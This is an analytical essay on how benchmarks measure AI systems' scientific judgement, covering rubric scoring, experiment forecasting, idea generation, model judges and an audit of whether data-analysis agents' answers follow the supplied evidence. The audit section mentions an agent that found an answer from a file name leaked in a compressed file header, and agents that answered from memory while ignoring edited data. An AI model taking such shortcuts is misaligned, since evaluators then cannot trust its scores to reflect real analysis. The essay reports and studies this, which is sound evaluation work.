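For Apodex's averages of 6.7 and 6.9, the formula gives pass rates of 57% and 62%, close to the reported 55.0% and 63.3%. GPT-5.2's pass rate of 25% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.54, so by this estimate it earned about 54% of the available points. That is 23 percentage points below its olympiad score, whereas its pass rate is 52 points below. Lowering the threshold from seven to six would have raised its pass rate to about 48%.

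The estimate is uncertain because the model has been checked against only two results from one system. If GPT-5.2 tended to solve a problem completely or not at all, its average could be much lower than 54%. Partial credit might also have raised the 77% on the olympiad track, which gives none. But the threshold could plausibly account for half the gap. It also makes small marking errors matter, since OpenAI's guidelines allow the judge's total to differ from a human's by half a point, enough to turn a 6.5 into a pass.

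A threshold makes sense because a plan with six sound steps and four mistaken ones may be useless. But points for good steps don't guarantee a correct conclusion. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses in single-cell biology, scores both the steps and the final answer. All but two of the 1,068 runs that received a rubric score earned some credit, but only 11.7% of runs reached the correct final answer. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, only 47 did. A system could therefore pass a rubric at seven points and still be wrong about what a researcher most needed to know.

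Harder content probably explains some of the rest. Olympiad problems draw on topics common in international competitions, whereas the research problems come from the writers' own specialties. When Wang and colleagues examined failed answers, they found faulty reasoning, miscalculations, factual errors and misunderstandings of niche concepts, all of which a conventional exam could detect. The two tracks also used different filters against OpenAI's models, and a stricter filter on either would have changed the gap even if the models' abilities had stayed the same.

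Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised its olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1% and its research score from 18% to 25%. The odds of success rose by similar factors, about 1.6 on the olympiad track and 1.5 on the research track. This is mild evidence that the research problems don't require a separate kind of judgement, because if they did, we would expect longer reasoning to help clearly less on that track. The evidence is only mild because longer reasoning might improve judgement too.

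Rubrics like the phthalocyanine one would widen the gap, because a system can lose points for failing to guess what the writer meant. Physics rubric items are often equations, which are less ambiguous, but a solver can lose several points for one mistake. In a published problem about waves in a plasma, for example, solvers earn one point for a general formula and another for simplifying it at low temperature, so an error in the first may make the second wrong too.

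A human baseline would help separate these explanations. If specialists did as well on research problems in their own fields as on the olympiad problems, the models' drop would suggest that they lacked something researchers have. If specialists also dropped from 77% to 25%, the research problems would simply be harder or worse marked. Wang and colleagues did not collect a baseline, and they note that the problems are so specialised that each may need its own experts. Without a baseline, the gap is weak evidence about research judgement and doesn't show how a laureate would compare with GPT-5.2 on either track.

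### Rubrics in applied life science

In June 2026, OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a much larger set of rubric-marked tasks for biology and drug development. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes research as reconciling conflicting results, fixing laboratory tests that have gone wrong and deciding what to do next under uncertainty. According to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, 173 PhD-level scientists with industry experience helped build the 750 tasks, which have 19,020 rubric criteria in total, about 25 per task. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, passed 36.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5.

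With 750 tasks, the sampling margin on the 36.1% score is about 3.4 points, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. But LabCritics points out that OpenAI built the benchmark, ran it and used it to present its own model. A further 453 experts reviewed the benchmark, but their approval can't serve as a human baseline because reviewing a task is different from attempting it under a time limit.

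GPT-Rosalind's pass rate also shouldn't be compared directly with FrontierScience scores, because pass rates depend heavily on the score required to pass. Suppose a task has 25 equally weighted criteria and a system has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. To meet all 25 on 36% of tasks, it would need a 96% chance on each criterion. If passing required only 18, a chance of about two-thirds would produce the same pass rate.

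OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience consists of "constrained, expert-written problems" and leaves out much of scientists' everyday work, including inventing new hypotheses and using real experimental equipment. Better rubrics would not remove this limit. The benchmark also supplies the questions, so it can't test skill in choosing them.

### From research projects to questions

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tried to keep questions connected to the research they come from. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose *projects* that interested them and divided each one into *scenarios*, pieces of scientific reasoning that recur across many projects. For example, designing a new way to synthesize artemisinin, a malaria drug, involves predicting the products of reactions and working out a molecule's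 structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond in a magnetic field.

For each scenario, the experts wrote questions or generated them from open datasets, and kept only those the panel agreed were valid and correct. SDE has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios, and eight projects that a model attempts as a whole. The questions resemble those in ordinary exams, and a computer can score the answers.

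The best models of late 2025 scored 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. GPT-5, which had the top scores in materials science and physics, got 86% on GPQA Diamond. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that exam performance overstates readiness for discovery. They may be right, but the questions differ in difficulty as well as in kind, which also weakens the comparison between FrontierScience's tracks. The panels deliberately included some scenarios that human experts cannot handle without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal atom from a compound's structure alone.

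The differences between scenarios are more useful. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients) but only 23% on finding structures from NMR spectra. A chemist deciding whether to rely on GPT-5 would learn little from its average across the two. The domain averages are also sensitive to a few questions, because each scenario counts equally however many questions it has. One of the five questions on infrared spectra affects the chemistry score by 1.7 points, about ten times as much as one of the 48 on retrosynthesis.

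Leading models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. Four of them made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous crystal. Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned from similar data. Errors in the answer key could also produce this pattern, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed, so identical wrong answers are a good reason to recheck the key.

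### Whether good answers lead to good projects

At the project level, the model takes part in a repeated search that starts with a pool of hypotheses, which may be molecules, crystal structures or equations. The model reads some of them and proposes new ones by altering, combining or replacing them. A program then scores each proposal, and a fixed rule keeps the best for the next round. The search stops when the results stabilize or it reaches its limit on calculations. Song and colleagues mainly compared four models: GPT-5, a version of GPT-5 that does not reason at length, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

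Scores on questions only partly predicted results on projects. Models that did well on questions about molecular properties were also good at improving organic molecules. All the models did poorly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter physics, and most also failed at a related project, which was to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting magnets. Only DeepSeek-R1 beat an ordinary evolutionary search on that project.

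Two projects were exceptions to this pattern, in opposite directions. No model did well on questions about transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. Yet three models found the complex whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field, out of 1.37 million candidates, within 100 suggestions. A random search of 100 candidates would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

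In retrosynthesis, the models answered individual questions well but often produced invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a complete route, and they did not beat older specialised programs. GPT-4o, an older model, did better than GPT-5. This may be partly because errors accumulate. If a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each step right, only 38% of its six-step routes would be entirely correct. GPT-5 also proposed longer routes, which give more opportunities for mistakes.

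Song and colleagues attribute the success with metal complexes partly to serendipity, but feedback seems a better explanation. A program scores the model's suggestions after each round, so the model can improve them by identifying which changes help, even if it is wrong about the exact properties of every complex. In retrosynthesis, however, one invalid step ruins the route, even if the overall strategy is sensible. If feedback is the explanation, a model's score on questions should best predict its success on projects that offer few chances to correct a mistake. Eight projects and one search method are too few to test this properly.

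The project level also includes more of the scientific process than FrontierScience does, because the model has to use results to decide what to propose next. But much of the research judgement comes from people or fixed rules. The researchers chose the goals, the range of possible hypotheses and the programs that measured success. Song and colleagues say the design tests the decision to abandon a line of inquiry, but in their searches the ranking rule discarded weak candidates and a preset condition ended the work. The model could also treat every calculated value as the score to improve, so it never had to judge whether a surprising result was reliable.

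## Judging ideas and predicting experiments before they are run

In SDE's searches, a program scored every hypothesis as the model proposed it, so a bad suggestion wasted little effort. A biologist may have to choose which experiment to spend a year on without knowing what it will show. Researchers have tested AI systems on two parts of that choice: predicting how an experiment will turn out, and telling a promising idea from a weak one.

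### Predicting the results of real experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction tasks based on real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam. All the experiments come from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. Specialists separated each experiment's set-up from its outcome, wrote a question about the outcome and listed facts from earlier work that might help answer it. The models could not search the web, where they might have found the paper.

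One task describes a study of white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys. The experimenters measured social tolerance by how many monkeys would feed close together, and also measured how well the monkeys opened puzzle boxes containing food. The model has to pick the most likely of four outcomes. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins scored lower on both measures. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice. Another 32% require a prediction in words, which a model judge marks against a rubric, and 28% require a number, which must fall within a range that specialists set.

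| Forecaster | Correct | Correct with background facts | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 3.6 |
| Human specialists | 20.3% | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small, older model) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 4.2 |

A model that guessed randomly on the multiple-choice tasks, which have three or four options, and got everything else wrong would score about 10 to 13% on the whole test. The weakest model scored barely above that. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so Gemini 3 Pro's five-point lead over the human specialists could be due to chance.

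The low scores partly reflect strict marking. One question is about how dopamine affects the way mice lose a learned fear. Its rubric has seven conditions, and a correct answer may have to meet all of them, though a neuroscientist deciding whether to run the experiment might care about only one or two. The accepted ranges for numerical answers also vary a lot. For the response time of a light-absorbing electrode, any answer from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds is correct, whereas for the drift of an optical device the range is only 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. An accuracy of 25% is therefore a poor measure of how useful a model's predictions would be in a laboratory. The comparison with people is more informative, because their answers were marked the same way.

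About three-quarters of the human specialists had doctorates, and Sehwag and colleagues tried to give them questions in their own subfields. The matching can't always have been close, because the published list of specialisms for particle physics includes zoology. The specialists scored 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. The low chemistry score could mean that chemistry experiments are hard to predict or that the chemists were working outside their areas. The baseline represents ordinary specialists rather than laureates.

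### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she says they will. Suppose she gives ten experiments an 80% chance of success and ten others a 30% chance. If eight of the first ten and three of the second ten succeed, she is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who gives all twenty a 55% chance is also calibrated, because eleven of the twenty succeed, but his forecasts don't help anyone choose which experiments to run. A useful forecaster must also separate likely successes from unlikely ones, an ability statisticians call *resolution*.

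In SciPredict, models and people rated their confidence and each task's feasibility from 1 to 5. Scale AI defines a feasibility of 1 as meaning that nobody could predict the outcome without doing the experiment, and 5 as meaning that prediction is highly feasible. These ratings are not probabilities, so they can show resolution but not calibration in the strict sense. Sehwag and colleagues use "calibration" for both.

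People's accuracy rose from about 5% on tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was around 20% whatever rating they gave. This difference matters more than the accuracy scores, because a laboratory could make good use of someone who is usually wrong but knows which few predictions to trust. It could do much less with a model whose ratings don't show which predictions are right.

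However, the 80% figure may rest on few answers. People got only 20% right overall, so they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of the tasks, assuming they got at least 5% of the rest right. They may have given it to far fewer.

The models did better on the tasks that people had rated feasible, so some outcomes were easier to predict, but the models did not recognise which ones. A human specialist could perhaps choose which questions to put to a model.

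One published human answer suggests how people can tell whether a result is predictable. The question asked for a ratio describing fluctuations in the number of protons produced when gold nuclei collide. The specialist cited an earlier run of the same experiment that had found about 0.4, gave 0.4 as the answer, and rated the task very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Knowing of a close precedent is part of research judgement, but it helps least with the unprecedented experiments that win scientists prizes. The answer also cites specific figures in earlier papers, so people could apparently consult the literature, while the models could not search. That would have given people an advantage in both accuracy and resolution.

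SciPredict scores depend only partly on the ability that exams measure. Across the models, their correlation with Humanity's Last Exam scores was about 0.46, so exam scores account for roughly a fifth of the variation in SciPredict scores. Sampling error would lower the measured correlation even if the two abilities were perfectly related, so they may be more closely related than this figure suggests.

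All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current systems. Later models are also harder to test on the same tasks, because their training data may include some of the papers. Writing the tasks took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000, so replacing them for each new generation of models would be expensive.

### Theoretical results and future advances

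Newer models have done much better on unseen results in theoretical science. *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning* (Manso, 2026), a talk OpenAI published in July, describes a test based on 260 recent papers in seven fields. Gabriel Manso, a doctoral student at MIT, built the test with Claudio Verdun and Neil Thompson. They drew the papers at random from leading institutions' work that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

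The model receives a question that an expert could have asked before the paper existed, along with the *premises*, the minimum set-up that makes the question well posed. For example, one paper adds a term to Einstein's theory of gravity, and the question is how large that term can be. The model works through the problem using 22 tools that can check individual steps. A model judge then checks both the reasoning and the conclusion against an answer key, a list of required steps and a list of tempting mistakes.

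GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the problems in quantum physics and 22% of those in general relativity. If the papers were spread evenly across the seven fields, each field had about 37, and the margins of error are roughly 16 and 13 points. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Across all seven fields, GPT-5.5 fully solved about five times as many problems as o3, an OpenAI model from a year earlier. An attempt took about 20 minutes and cost $5.

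Manso kept only papers whose results could be reached by reasoning alone, so his test doesn't show whether AI systems can predict experiments. It is closer to FrontierScience, with the advantage that the answers were new. The talk included no human baseline. The premises also make the task easier than the original research, because whoever wrote them already knew which assumptions led to an answer, and a theorist often spends months finding those assumptions.

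*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can foresee entire advances. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. In one of them, researchers found a type of drug that strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. Given four possible methods for achieving an advance, GPT-5.4 picked the one that had worked 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

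GPT-5.4 answered no to the painkiller question on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That is a sensible rule, since most of the specific findings one could describe never appear. Wu and colleagues wrote their questions from papers that did appear, but they altered some of the claims to make them false, so always answering no would have scored 57%, more than any of the six models. Poor foresight may not fully explain GPT-5.4's low score, because the model did hardly any better on advances from before its training cutoff, which its training data could have covered.

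The models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. This is partly because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Advances that took longer than expected are missing, so even a good forecaster would tend to predict dates that are too late for the ones included.

### Human and AI research ideas

Predicting outcomes helps only once someone has proposed an experiment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and AI. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote ideas, and 79, including some of the writers, reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the organisers put all the ideas into a similar style to hide their origin.

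Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10) but slightly less feasible. The result attracted attention because it seemed to show that a model could already outdo specialists at one of the most creative parts of research. But the human ideas were probably not the specialists' best, since most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and researchers with a very good idea might prefer to keep it to themselves.

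A follow-up by the same three researchers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Forty-three researchers each took one idea at random (24 ideas came from the AI system and 19 from people), spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper. Agents might still be unable to do this work, since *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that they cannot yet carry out ideas that scientists give them. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

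The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. The AI proposals may have had faults that were hard to see until someone tried them. This is more plausible than the AI ideas having gone to weaker researchers, because the ideas were assigned at random. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and they seem to have imagined better results for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

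The study covered 43 projects in one field and used a model from 2024, so it can't show that current systems have the same weakness. It does show that a statistically significant difference in specialists' blind ratings of ideas can disappear once the projects are carried out. Scores for ideas on paper are therefore weak evidence of the ability to choose good research, for people as well as for models.

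### Model judges of novelty

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to let models judge the ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this with research questions, which are simpler to compare than full proposals. The researchers used models to reconstruct the questions addressed by 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models then read the earlier work behind each paper and proposed five questions of their own. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the best of the five with the paper's own question.

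Two human experts judged 50 of these comparisons without knowing the source of each question. They considered only how non-obvious the questions were.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the model judges are unreliable because they favour questions that experts find less original. The table supports part of this, but the comparison gives GPT-5.5 five attempts against the authors' one question. If a judge ranked all six questions at random, without ties, the best of GPT-5.5's five would beat the authors' question five times in six, or 83% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of this sample and 79% of the full set. These figures are close to what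 we would expect from a judge with no preference, so they are not good evidence of a bias towards AI-written questions.

The first expert's strong preference for the authors' questions is harder to dismiss, since GPT-5.5 had the advantage of several attempts. The second expert's preference, 28 to 19, could be due to chance. Both experts may also have been comparing GPT-5.5 with an unusually high standard, because the authors' questions came from the most-cited tenth of papers in their subfields and the models that reconstructed them had read the finished work.

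The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of the comparisons, against about 49% expected by chance given how often each chose each answer. Agreement between an expert and a model judge ranged from 22% to 40%, only two to four points above chance. The models were therefore poor substitutes for either expert, though agreement between the experts was also limited.

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to its source papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate this fault specifically, scoring questions from 0 to 3 for dependence on a single source. GPT-5.5's questions scored 1.35, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions. Gemini could therefore detect the fault, but it had little effect on the model's judgments of novelty. A more specific rubric might fix this.

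### Whether forecasts can reveal a great scientist's judgement

There are good reasons to doubt that any of these tests measures the judgement that top scientists are known for. Experts disagree about which ideas are good, so there may be no reliable standard for marking a choice. Most good ideas fail, so an idea's failure is weak evidence that choosing it was a mistake. Surprising results are ones that informed people did not expect, so a forecaster who always followed expert opinion might do well on SciPredict and still miss every discovery that later won a prize.

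Because most ideas fail, it is hard to tell from an individual scientist's record how well they choose ideas. If one researcher picks ideas that succeed 10% of the time, another picks ideas that succeed 5% of the time, and each pursues twenty in a career, the second will have at least as many successes as the first about 39% of the time.

Repeated forecasts can overcome much of this. An AI system can make thousands of predictions in a week, and experiments eventually show which were right, whether or not experts agreed beforehand. About 290 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between forecasters who are right 20% and 30% of the time. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,100. SciPredict has 405 tasks, which is enough to detect the ten-point difference but not the five-point one.

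Forecasting tests can also reward forecasters for taking surprising possibilities seriously, as long as they give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 long shots a 20% chance of success, while another gives each a 2% chance. If 20 succeed, both would score 80% on yes-or-no answers, because both would say no every time. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), distinguishes them. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.19, where lower is better. SciPredict's marking gives no credit for assigning a realistic chance to an unlikely result, so it can't measure this skill.

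This reply answers the objections about failure and surprise better than the one about choosing ideas. Forecasting questions cover only experiments that somebody thought worth doing, and benchmarks based on papers also omit most experiments that failed and went unpublished. A system could therefore forecast other people's results very well without ever thinking of an experiment that nobody else would have run. Poor forecasting would still count against a claim of Nobel-level judgement, since a scientist who can't tell likely results from unlikely ones will waste much of her time.

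## Analysing data: GeneBench-Pro and whether answers follow the evidence

Several benchmarks give agents biological data and score their conclusions. A correct conclusion is good evidence of analytical skill only if the agent reached it from the data, and a recent audit suggests that agents can often reach correct conclusions without relying on the data.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

In June 2026, Jeremy Li and Andrew Ho of OpenAI released *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 problems in genomics, quantitative biology and medicine. Each problem gives an agent a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. A practical decision depends on the estimate. In one case study from OpenAI's *Genebench-Pro के अंदर* [Inside Genebench-Pro] (2026), the agent has to judge whether a drug aimed at a gene called TXR1 would benefit patients whose tumours have a DNA rearrangement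 that activates the gene. TXR1 and the drug are both invented, so the agent can't recall the answer or look it up.

The data are invented too. Real datasets often make poor exam questions because two competent analysts can choose different cut-offs and get different numbers, so the answer key reflects whichever cut-off the question's writer preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that the designers avoided this by simulating every dataset, so they know the true value. They made the range of accepted answers wide enough to include the results of any reasonable analysis, and checked that plausible but mistaken analyses fell outside it.

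GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of testing, passed 28.7% of the problems, or about 37 of the 129. With Pro mode, it passed 31.5%. The margin of error is about eight points, so the difference between the two settings could easily be due to chance. The improvement on earlier models is much larger, as GPT-5 scored below 5% when OpenAI began building the first version of GeneBench. OpenAI thought that systems might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of 2026.

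These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, later ran Opus 5.5 three times on each of four public problems, and it passed five of the 12 runs (42%). Every Claude model they tried failed the same two problems, so this pass rate is a poor guide to how Opus 5.5 would do on the other 125 problems.

OpenAI sent 82 of the problems to outside specialists, who estimated that a typical one would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. At OpenAI's assumed rate of $200 an hour, an expert would cost $4,000 to $8,000 per problem, compared with a few dollars for an agent. The estimate covers how long an expert would need but not how often the expert would be right, so it is not a human baseline.

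OpenAI says the benchmark tests "research taste", meaning the judgement calls that shape an analysis, such as when to abandon an initial plan. This is closer to research judgement than anything in a written exam. One reviewer, Lex Flagel of the genetics company Gencove, observed that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they weren't cautious enough. An agent that can fit the right statistical model may still get the wrong answer if it never checks the labels.

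However, the designers planted these discrepancies, so the benchmark covers only the kinds of fault they thought of. They also chose the quantity to estimate. Another reviewer, Cyrillus Tan of the New York Genome Center, warned that the wording of a prompt can greatly affect which analyses seem allowed, so some failures may come from misunderstanding the task.

### Editing the evidence

When a benchmark uses published data, a model is more likely to answer from memory because it may have read the paper. Zhang and Li investigated how often a correct answer on such a benchmark has *evidence grounding*, meaning the answer depends on the supplied data and changes when those data change.

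Zhang and Li used BAISBench, which has 193 multiple-choice questions based on 41 published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Zhang and Li looked for questions that a single statistic from the supplied data could settle, and found only 22. In four of these, the data didn't support the answer key, which left 18.

For each question, they made three altered versions of the data:

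- In the *preserved* version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the correct answer the same.
- In the *withdrawn* version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- In the *reversed* version, they changed the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They chose each statistic in advance and recalculated it on every altered file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of their editing. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name hidden in the header of a compressed file.

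The same agent then attempted every version of a question, starting afresh each time and without web access. Zhang and Li combined the results into a measure called *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA). To earn credit, an agent must do three things: answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or report that the data are insufficient when the evidence is withdrawn, and switch to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed. In symbols:

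EGA = P( a(E) = k and [ a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ] and a(R) = k′ )

Here a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, *k* is the answer key, and *k′* is the option that the reversed data support. flag(W) means that the agent reported that the withdrawn data could not settle the question. A stricter version of the measure requires this report, so an agent can't earn credit by guessing a different option.

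### The deleted gene

In one question, an agent must choose which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon" from PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer is PECAM1. In the original data, this gene is much more active in endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, than in other cells, so an agent can find the answer by comparing averages.

Zhang and Li ran Claude Opus 5.5 on data from which they had deleted the gene PECAM1. The model wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and received full credit under BAISBench's scoring rule. The other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, so a biologist could rule them out without opening the file.

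In the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so that PAX7 appeared to mark the endothelial cells. They ran six agents a total of 16 times on each version of this question, and all 16 runs gave the correct answer on the original data. After the swap, five runs switched to PAX7 and eleven kept PECAM1. Only three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, also reported that the data were insufficient in the version with data withdrawn. Accuracy on this question was therefore 100%, while EGA was 3/16, or 19%. BAISBench's own scoring rule would give full marks to the eleven runs that ignored the swap and zero to the five that followed it.

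The agents are partly excused by the wording of this question, which is about which gene *was used* in a published study. Editing a file can't change that, so PECAM1 remained the true answer. The example is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the question than in Opus 5.5.

### Why one run is not enough

An evaluator who sees only the original run can't be sure whether the answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li prove this by imagining two agents that produce the same code, written reasoning and answer on the original data. Both open the file, compare the averages and answer PECAM1. If the data had supported PAX7, the first agent would have answered PAX7, but the second would still have answered PECAM1. Any method of marking the original run must give both agents the same score, so telling them apart requires a run on different data.

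The proof rules out certainty, but a transcript can still provide evidence. If an agent never opened the data file, it didn't use it. But an agent that carried out a flawless analysis may have settled on its answer first, like a student who works backwards from the solution at the end of a textbook.

A single run on reversed data would be much more informative than one on the original data. An agent that answers PAX7 on the reversed data has almost certainly used the file, since nothing in its training would suggest that answer. Benchmark designers could include reversed datasets and mark responses against the new answer, but this would penalise an agent that had good reason to distrust the data.

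### Accuracy with and without the data

Across the 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions with one correct answer. The models' average EGA was 41%.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
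| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Shuffling and renaming the data changed the Claude models' answers no more often than rerunning the models did. The changes after withdrawal and reversal are therefore unlikely to be random variation.

When the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude models said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs they still chose the original answer. The multiple-choice format gave them no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the models chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. Credit for the original answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%, so much of the failure to respond to missing evidence came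 from the format. The new option made much less difference on reversed data, where the models still gave the original answer in about a fifth of runs.

The weakest model, Haiku, had the highest EGA, but this does not establish that stronger models rely less on evidence. Haiku sometimes changed its answer when data were withdrawn without saying why, which earns credit under the ordinary measure. Under the strict measure, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

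### Hiding the gene names

Agents might ignore reversed data because they can't analyse it, or because they trust what they already know. To find out which, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. An agent could still compare averages, but it could no longer recognise genes such as PECAM1.

The Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, when they had no data, but only from 94% to 91% when they had it. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The models could evidently do the analysis, so prior knowledge seems to be the main reason they hadn't followed the evidence before.

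Another of Zhang and Li's results is evidence against the idea that prior knowledge competes with the data. Agents followed reversals slightly more often on questions they could answer without data (62% of runs) than on other questions (57%), but they should have followed them less often if prior knowledge were competing. The experiment with hidden names is better evidence because it compares the same questions with and without recognisable genes, whereas this result compares questions that differ in many ways.

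Agents could still answer by elimination when the gene names were hidden. When Zhang and Li deleted the coded gene, agents often checked the other three, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. Agents received 52% of the credit on withdrawn data with the names hidden, compared with 79% with the names visible.

The sample is too small to give precise rates. The Claude results come from 162 runs on the original data (three models, each run three times on each of 18 questions), but runs on the same question tend to have the same outcome. If all 162 were independent, the margin of error on an EGA of 41% would be about eight points. If runs on the same question always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 18 observations, and the margin would be about 23 points. The true margin is probably between these figures.

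The 18 questions are also unrepresentative, because Zhang and Li could use only questions that a single statistic settles. Six of them ask about marker genes, which appear in textbooks, and the Claude models answered these correctly 96% of the time without data. Questions that require longer analyses may be harder to answer from memory. The audit is good evidence that a model can score highly even when its answers are weakly grounded in the evidence, but the 41% figure may not hold for the rest of BAISBench, let alone for other benchmarks.

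### When ignoring the data is reasonable

An agent that keeps its answer after a reversal might be reasoning well. Suppose it has prior odds of 99 to 1 that PECAM1 is the right answer, and the new data are ten times as likely if PAX7 is right. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

99/1 × 1/10 = 9.9/1

Odds of 9.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9.9/10.9, or about 91%. The agent should still answer PECAM1, but with less confidence than its initial 99%.

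Data from thousands of cells might provide much stronger evidence than 10 to 1, but its strength is limited because a mislabelled gene would make all the cells misleading in the same way. If this happened in one dataset in 1,000, the data could favour PAX7 by at most 1,000 to 1. That could overturn prior odds of 99 to 1, but not 10,000 to 1, which may be reasonable for a textbook marker.

One of the audit's own cases fits this defence well. Zhang and Li moved the values for RHO, a gene characteristic of the retina's rod cells, from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO was far more active in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Its suspicion about the column was close to the truth, since the researchers had moved those values. This counts as a failure under EGA, although many biologists would have drawn the same conclusion.

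Suspicion of an error probably doesn't justify most of the runs that kept the original answer. Zhang and Li report that the majority of these runs never mentioned a conflict, which a careful analyst would have reported. Agents also had less reason to suspect an error when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cell types, yet they followed only 67% of those reversals.

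BAISBench's original score would be poor evidence of data analysis even if every agent had been perfectly rational. An agent with prior odds of 99 to 1 gives the same answer before and after it opens the file, so its correct answer shows that it knew the biology. On these 18 questions, a system with the Claude models' knowledge and no ability to analyse data would score about 83%, while a perfect analyst would score 100%. That is a difference of about three questions, and only those questions can show skill with data.

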